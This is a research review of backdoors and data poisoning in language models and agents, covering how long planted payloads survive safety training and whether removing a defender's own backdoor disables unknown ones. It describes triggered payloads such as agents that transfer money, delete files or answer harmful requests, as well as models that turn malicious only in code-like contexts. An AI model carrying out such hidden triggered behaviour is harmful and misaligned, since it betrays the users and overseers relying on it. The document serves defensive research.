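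These measures differ too much for their values to rank the payloads. The lowest poison rates can't rank them either, because the researchers reduced the rate only for gibberish, their most potent attack. For the models before post-training, they gave only sample answers, because most of the attacks were hard to measure until the models could hold a conversation. We therefore can't calculate retention for any of the payloads from this study.

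Jailbreaking fared worst, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that conventional safety training overwrites the backdoor. This may be because the harmful requests in the poison came from the same public dataset that later supplied the safe answers for SFT and DPO, so the safety training taught the opposite behaviour on very similar requests. It did not counter any of the other payloads as directly.

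But the trigger still had a drastic effect on the jailbreaking models, often making their answers to harmful requests incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have had too little pretraining to learn a pattern as complex as a coherent answer to a harmful request. Their samples from before post-training support this. The largest model could already repeat a 50-token prompt exactly, but its answer to a triggered harmful request rambled. The jailbreaking payload may never have been properly installed, in which case its absence at the end is weak evidence that safety training can remove it.

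Incoherent text would also count as a success in the gibberish test, so the same damage to a model can count as a working backdoor for one payload and a failed one for another.

Gibberish may owe its high score to this tolerance, because almost any nonsense counts as gibberish, while a command has to be right in every essential part. Hu and colleagues' agents had a single fixed command as their payload, which looks at least as simple as gibberish. The command's average ASR after all training was at most 3.2% when the poison consisted of sample conversations, as it did for gibberish, with the same poison rate and amount of pretraining text. The models, triggers and later training were different, so payload isn't the only possible cause.

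### When the payload is general malice

A payload can be much broader than anything in its training data. Dubiński and colleagues, for example, produced general malice by training models on insecure code. In one set of experiments, they diluted the insecure code with HHH (helpful, harmless, honest) answers before training, then asked the models eight open questions, both normally and with a system prompt that requested the answer as a Python string.

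| Share of insecure code | Model | Malicious answers, normal prompt | Malicious answers, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Dilution almost eliminated malicious behavior on normal prompts but left much of it on coding prompts. This may be because the HHH answers worked like the untriggered examples in a deliberate backdoor, showing the model where to behave well. The model could then fit both kinds of data by being malicious only in contexts that resembled code.

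Training GPT-4o on the HHH answers after the insecure code removed the behaviour far more effectively. After 10,000 HHH answers, 0.41% of the model's answers to coding prompts were malicious, about ten times the rate on normal prompts, so very little of the behaviour survived. If the 0.41% covers all eight questions in all three training runs, it amounts to about ten answers in 2,400. If the rate before HHH training was near the 25% in the table, retention was below 0.02.

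The remaining misbehaviour also varied by question. In the GPT-4o model that the researchers examined question by question, it was substantial on only two of the eight questions. In the dilution experiments, the rate on some questions peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code, even though the average rose steadily. The ASR of such a broad payload therefore depends heavily on which questions the testers ask. Removal training can eliminate the payload for most questions but leave it working for a few.

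Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour look expected, in the hope that the model will behave well without the instruction. This method is meant to prevent the model from learning the behaviour in the usual way rather than remove it afterwards. In one test, the training data contained 3,000 harmless examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the models said they were Hitler in 31% of answers when asked their name in that format.

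The researchers then trained ten models with a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without this prompt, seven models claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers, but the rate was close to 100% when the prompt was restored. Some similar prompts also triggered the claim, though their effect varied widely between models. An instruction never to adopt an unexpected character triggered it too.

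## When removing one backdoor removes others

Training on the trigger with ordinary answers can remove a backdoor, but only a developer who knows the trigger can do this.

Several groups have proposed removing an unknown backdoor by planting a second one with a trigger the defender chooses, then training the model to ignore that trigger. If the two backdoors rely on the same parts of the model, this training might also disable the unknown one.

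The similarity between two backdoors could depend on their payloads or their triggers. Bouger and colleagues kept the form of the trigger constant and varied the payload. Huang and colleagues used four types of trigger, so their results show more about the trigger, although their payloads also varied.

### Eight payloads behind one kind of trigger

Bouger and colleagues put eight backdoors into each model. Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", and the payloads fell into four classes:

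- Language: the text continues in French or in German.
- Sentiment: the text turns very positive or very negative.
- Fixed sentence: the model writes "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".
- Case: the text continues in capitals only or in lower case only.

They inserted the backdoors by continuing the pretraining of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each backdoor, they truncated 1% of the web pages in the training data to 25 to 50 words, then added the trigger and the payload. Fifty steps of 1,024 samples were enough, so each model saw about 500 examples per backdoor. The Gaperon models already had their language backdoors from pretraining, so they needed only the other six.

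To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained a copy of the model for 20 steps on new pages. The trigger appeared in 1% of these pages, but this time the page's own text followed it. About 200 such examples taught the model to ignore the trigger. They then tested all eight triggers on 1,000 prompts each.

They also trained a control copy on pages without any triggers, and its backdoors kept their ASR. Ordinary forgetting therefore doesn't explain what the removal runs did to other backdoors. (Twenty steps is a short run, so the control says little about whether longer clean training would have removed them.)

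In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one. More surprisingly, removing either case backdoor also suppressed the French one, and removing a language backdoor suppressed the case backdoors. Scores on general benchmarks mostly stayed within a point of the control's.

In every model, the fixed sentences behaved differently from the other backdoors. Removing a backdoor from another class left the fixed sentences' average ASR close to 100%, while removing a fixed sentence weakened some of the other backdoors. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a behaviour does.

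A simpler explanation is that the model may have learned the four-word sentence with a much larger margin than the French payload. It saw the same four words after the trigger in all 500 or so examples, whereas every French continuation was different. Under greedy decoding, the ASR stays at 100% until that margin is gone. Narrow payloads weren't significantly harder to remove with pirate training than open-ended ones, so a payload that resists this kind of transfer isn't necessarily hard to remove by other means.

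The similar triggers are a more serious concern, because the model might have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row. That would help a defender only if the attacker had also chosen three odd words. This can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed sentences had the same kind of trigger and survived. In a small test, Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger of the positive-sentiment backdoor with ten owl emojis. Removing that backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on it. They attribute the weak transfer to the choice of payloads, since sentiment and French affected each other little to begin with, and a test with German or case payloads would have been more informative.

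In Gaperon-8B, removing the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added themselves, reduced the ASR of the language backdoors from pretraining, and vice versa. The researchers have in mind a defence in which a developer plants harmless backdoors during pretraining and removes them later, as a kind of vaccination. These results suggest that the defender's backdoor doesn't have to enter the model at the same stage as the attacker's.

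Transfer also increased with the share of removal examples that contained the trigger and with the learning rate. The control run used the standard learning rate, so some of the increase at high rates could be ordinary forgetting.

### The Cross Activation Shift Distance

Bouger and colleagues propose that removing one backdoor suppresses another when the two removals change the model in similar ways. They use the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) to measure how similar the changes are.

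Take one component ℓ of the model, such as an attention head, and record its activation at the last token of an input x. Let h be the activation before a removal and h′ the activation after it. The component's shift is

> d_ℓ(x) = 1 − cos(h, h′)

which is 0 if the activation still points in the same direction. Now average this shift over many English texts that end in the trigger of backdoor b. Removing b itself produces one list of average shifts, r_ℓ, which serves as the reference. Removing another backdoor, b′, produces a second list, s_ℓ, on the same texts. The distance is the sum of the differences:

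> CASD(b′, b) = Σ_ℓ | s_ℓ − r_ℓ |

Suppose a model has three components, and removing the French backdoor shifts them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. If removing the German backdoor shifts them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, the CASD is 0.2. If removing the "BOB" backdoor shifts them by 0.05, 0.1 and 0.05, the CASD is 0.7, and we should expect the French backdoor to survive the removal of "BOB".

The real models followed this pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, the removals that suppressed the French backdoor ended with a CASD below about 300, and the others stayed above that. The ASR typically remained high as this distance shrank, then fell steeply once the distance dropped below a threshold. The rank correlation between CASD and the remaining ASR was between 0.88 and 0.95 across the Llama and Qwen models, and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models.

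These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because a low CASD may be another sign that the removal worked rather than the reason it worked. The reference is the change in the model's activations when it stops producing French after the French trigger. Any other training that stops the French will probably change the activations in much the same way, since the model ends up writing ordinary English in both cases. CASD also compares only the sizes of the shifts, so two removals that push a component in opposite directions can look identical.

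A defender also can't use this distance to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires both the trigger and a model from which that backdoor has already been removed. The distance would be more useful if its value after the first few steps predicted the final ASR, and the delay before the ASR falls gives some reason to think it might.

### Four outcomes for an agent's backdoor

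Huang and colleagues tested the full defence on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen agent that handles banking, office files and daily errands. They first installed a backdoor, A, to represent the attacker's. They then added the defender's backdoor, B, through further training, and finally trained the agent to ignore B.

The trigger could be the user's city, a range of network addresses, the language of the request, or a formal writing style. The payloads included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money. A and B always differed in both trigger and payload, because a real defender wouldn't know either of the attacker's choices.

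The agent announced each trigger with a set phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", so the researchers could score whether it recognized the trigger separately from whether it carried out the action. The table shows the state of A after B was in place but before any training to remove B.

| Outcome for A | Rule | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | ASR and false trigger rate both below 5%, and the phrase mostly gone | 56 |
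| Rerouted | ASR at most 5%, but the phrase still appears at least half the time | 19 |
| Partly preserved | Anything in between | 10 |
| Persistent | ASR of at least 50% | 15 |
| Not counted | B failed to install | 15 |

Huang and colleagues ran 115 experiments and report that B erased about 56% of the original backdoors. According to their appendix, the percentages leave out the 15 experiments in which B failed to install. With those included, the figure is 49% (56 out of 115).

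The cause of the erasures is less clear. Installing B took two passes of further training, half of it on harmless sessions, and this training alone might have erased some of the backdoors. The researchers trained one set of models on harmless sessions only, but they did so to measure the model's usefulness and started from the unmodified Qwen model, so those runs can't serve as a control here.

The next step, training the agent to ignore B, brought A's ASR below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. This figure somewhat overstates how well the defence works, because the 40 runs over-represent backdoors that hadn't persisted through the previous step.

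Which AI model wrote the training examples also seemed to matter. Huang and colleagues took the five backdoors that had best survived B, with an ASR of 54% to 77%, and rebuilt them with sample sessions from a different model. The new versions also started with an ASR of 100%, but B erased four of the five. However, because the researchers had picked the strongest survivors, some of the originals had probably survived partly by luck. Rebuilding them with sessions from the original model might also have produced fewer survivors, so the comparison needs that control.

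### Rerouting

In the clearest cases of rerouting, A's trigger now produces B's payload instead of A's. For example, an agent that used to transfer money whenever the user was in a certain city might now delete a file instead.

"Rerouted" is a misleading name for much of that group. The new payload appeared at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 cases. In the other 11, the agent usually announced the trigger but produced neither payload reliably. Conversely, the "erased" group includes a few cases in which the phrase had disappeared but A's trigger still set off B's payload.

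Rerouting can help a defender, because the defender knows B's payload and is about to train it away. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) build their defence on this effect in *Backdoor Collapse*. They train a suspect model to respond to two triggers of their own with "What can I say", and add a penalty that pulls the model's final-layer activations for those two triggers together. Unknown triggers then tend to produce the same reply, and a second round of training replaces it with normal answers.

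One test backdoor made the model begin its answer with "Aha" after the phrase "Current year 2024". Ordinary fine-tuning left its attack success rate at 100% in Llama, 85% in Qwen and 23% in Mistral. After the defence, the rates were 0%, 0% and 9%. In another test, the trigger was a sentence structure and the payload was a harmful answer, and 23% of attacks still succeeded.

Rerouting is more of a problem when it is unintended. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) describes a similar failure in text classifiers, called trigger shifting. One common removal method trains the model to avoid the attacker's label on triggered examples. The label probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability the attacker's label loses goes to the other labels. If the attacker's label was "Business", the model may now label a triggered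 sports article "World". The original ASR is then zero, but the trigger still determines the answer. Testers should therefore check what the model does when the trigger is present, as well as whether the old payload is gone.

### Do triggers of one type share a fate?

The outcomes in the agent study were mostly hard to predict. Neither the payload's domain nor the choice between LoRA and full-weight training explained which backdoors survived. The only consistent pattern was that when A and B had triggers of the same type, B always erased or rerouted A.

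This result is narrower than it seems, because every same-type pair consisted of two cities or two languages. A and B couldn't share a trigger, and the experiments included only one range of network addresses and one writing style, so neither of those types could form a pair.

The announcements are also a confound. All the city triggers used the same phrase, and so did all the language triggers. The agent writes the phrase before it acts, so it partly learns to link the phrase to the action. Training on B teaches it to follow "Magic location detected!" with B's payload. When A's city comes up, the agent writes the same phrase and may take the action it learned most recently. A's payload would then disappear because of a phrase the researchers added for scoring, even if the model represents the two cities differently.

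The rerouted cases fit this account. B's payload took over in 6 of 10 cases when the two triggers had the same type and in 2 of 9 when the types differed. The samples are small, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in nine. A better experiment would include one condition in which every trigger has its own phrase, or none, and another in which triggers of different types share a phrase. If the phrase is responsible, a city trigger and a language trigger that share a phrase should behave as two city triggers do now.

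A real attacker has no reason to make an agent announce its trigger, so the defender can't count on this kind of overlap.

### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

Announcing the trigger and carrying out the payload are separate steps, and training can break the second while leaving the first intact. In these agents the payload almost never appeared without the phrase, so the ASR is roughly a product:

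> ASR = (share of triggers recognised) × (share of recognised triggers acted on)

The figures below are invented.

| State of the agent | Recognised | Acted on, if recognised | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Action removed | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Recognition removed | 1% | 98% | 1% |

Of the last two agents, the one that still recognises the trigger might need only a few examples to connect it to a harmful action again.

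Huang and colleagues deliberately produced the middle state. In one version of the removal training, the agent learned to announce B's trigger, decline the planted action and continue with the user's task. Afterwards it still announced the trigger every time, and its ASR was zero. This shows that an agent can announce a trigger without taking the planted action, which isn't surprising because the training examples taught that behaviour.

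The rerouted backdoors are better evidence, since nobody had trained the agent to recognise A's trigger without carrying out A's payload. With most of them, the agent still announced A's trigger nearly every time. The phrase can also understate what remains. The researchers found traces of the original trigger in one cleaned agent's internal states even though its answers had returned to normal.

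The other version of the removal training had the agent do the user's task without the announcement. It removed A in 21 of 22 runs, compared with 14 of 18 for the version that kept the announcement. Training that also discourages recognition may remove other backdoors more often, although the difference is only a few runs.

### Several backdoors at once

An attacker can install several backdoors in the hope that one survives. Huang and colleagues trained agents with two, three or four backdoors together, then added a defensive backdoor as before. It erased only 28 of the 78 original backdoors (36%), compared with 56% of backdoors installed alone. Most of the additional survivors were rerouted or partly preserved, and few kept full strength.

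The 20-point gap would be about 2.7 standard errors if all these results were independent, but many of them come from the same few agents, so the evidence is weaker than that. The researchers suggest that backdoors installed together reinforce one another. Longer training could also explain the gap. An agent that learns four backdoors may be trained on more poisoned sessions than an agent that learns one, and longer insertion made backdoors more robust in several earlier experiments.

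When the researchers trained an agent to ignore one of its original triggers, its other backdoors usually stopped working too. ASR fell below 5% for 52 of the 60 other backdoors. This included 4 of 6 in agents with two backdoors, all 18 in agents with three, and 30 of 36 in agents with four.

Training an agent to ignore the range of network addresses removed its other backdoors less often than training it to ignore a city, a language or the formal style did. In one agent trained to ignore the address range, a backdoor that sent money when the user wrote in French still had an ASR of 100%.

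The reason is unknown, but the position of the trigger can't explain it, because the city and the address appear in the same system prompt. The address was harder to learn in one comparison, where a backdoor triggered by French reached an ASR of 100% and one triggered by the address range reached 35% with the same LoRA settings, though their payloads also differed. Checking whether a number falls within a range may depend on parts of the model that the other triggers hardly use, so unlearning the address trigger wouldn't affect the other backdoors. Training on a different range or another numerical condition would show whether this is a general property of such triggers.

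### Must the defender guess the payload?

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) complements the experiment with eight payloads by keeping the payload the same and varying the trigger. The defender's backdoor and the unknown backdoor both made the model answer harmful requests. The defender's trigger was a made-up word, and the unknown trigger was a random string, a Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure. In Llama-3.1-8B, the unknown backdoor's ASR changed as follows.

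| Unknown trigger | At the start | After adding the known backdoor | After removing the known backdoor | After refusal training without any trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 81% | 1% | 58% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 92% | 7% | 88% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 80% | 2% | 24% |

The last column shows results for the original model when the researchers instead trained it to refuse harmful requests with no trigger attached. This worked much less well, so using the known trigger helped. Each figure comes from a single run with 99 prompts, but the differences are far too large for the choice of prompts to explain.

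These models had no announcements, so a shared phrase isn't necessary for transfer between different types of trigger. Adding the known backdoor also had almost no effect by itself, whereas in the agents it erased more than half of the originals. The payloads may explain this difference, because a second backdoor can compete with the first when its payload is different but not when it is the same.

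Removing one backdoor largely failed to remove another when their payloads differed. Iwahana and colleagues used an insult as the known backdoor's payload, and removing that backdoor barely reduced the ASR of the one that made the model answer harmful requests. They conclude that the defender has to know what the attacker wants the model to do, even if the trigger is unknown.

That seems to conflict with the transfer from case to language, and with the "Aha" backdoor, whose payload the defenders hadn't guessed. One difference is the kind of prompt. All eight web-text backdoors worked on the same sort of page, so training against one also covered the others' inputs. The insult appeared in answers to harmless requests, and training to remove it would have included few, if any, harmful requests. The secret key in Gemma and Qwen probably survived training on its own trigger for a similar reason.

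If this explanation is right, a defender might not need to guess the payload, as long as the known trigger appears in every kind of request an attacker might care about. Iwahana and colleagues instead suggest planting several known backdoors with different payloads and removing them all together. They warn that this would take more computation and could make the model less useful. Repeating their failed test with harmful requests added to the removal data would show which remedy is needed.
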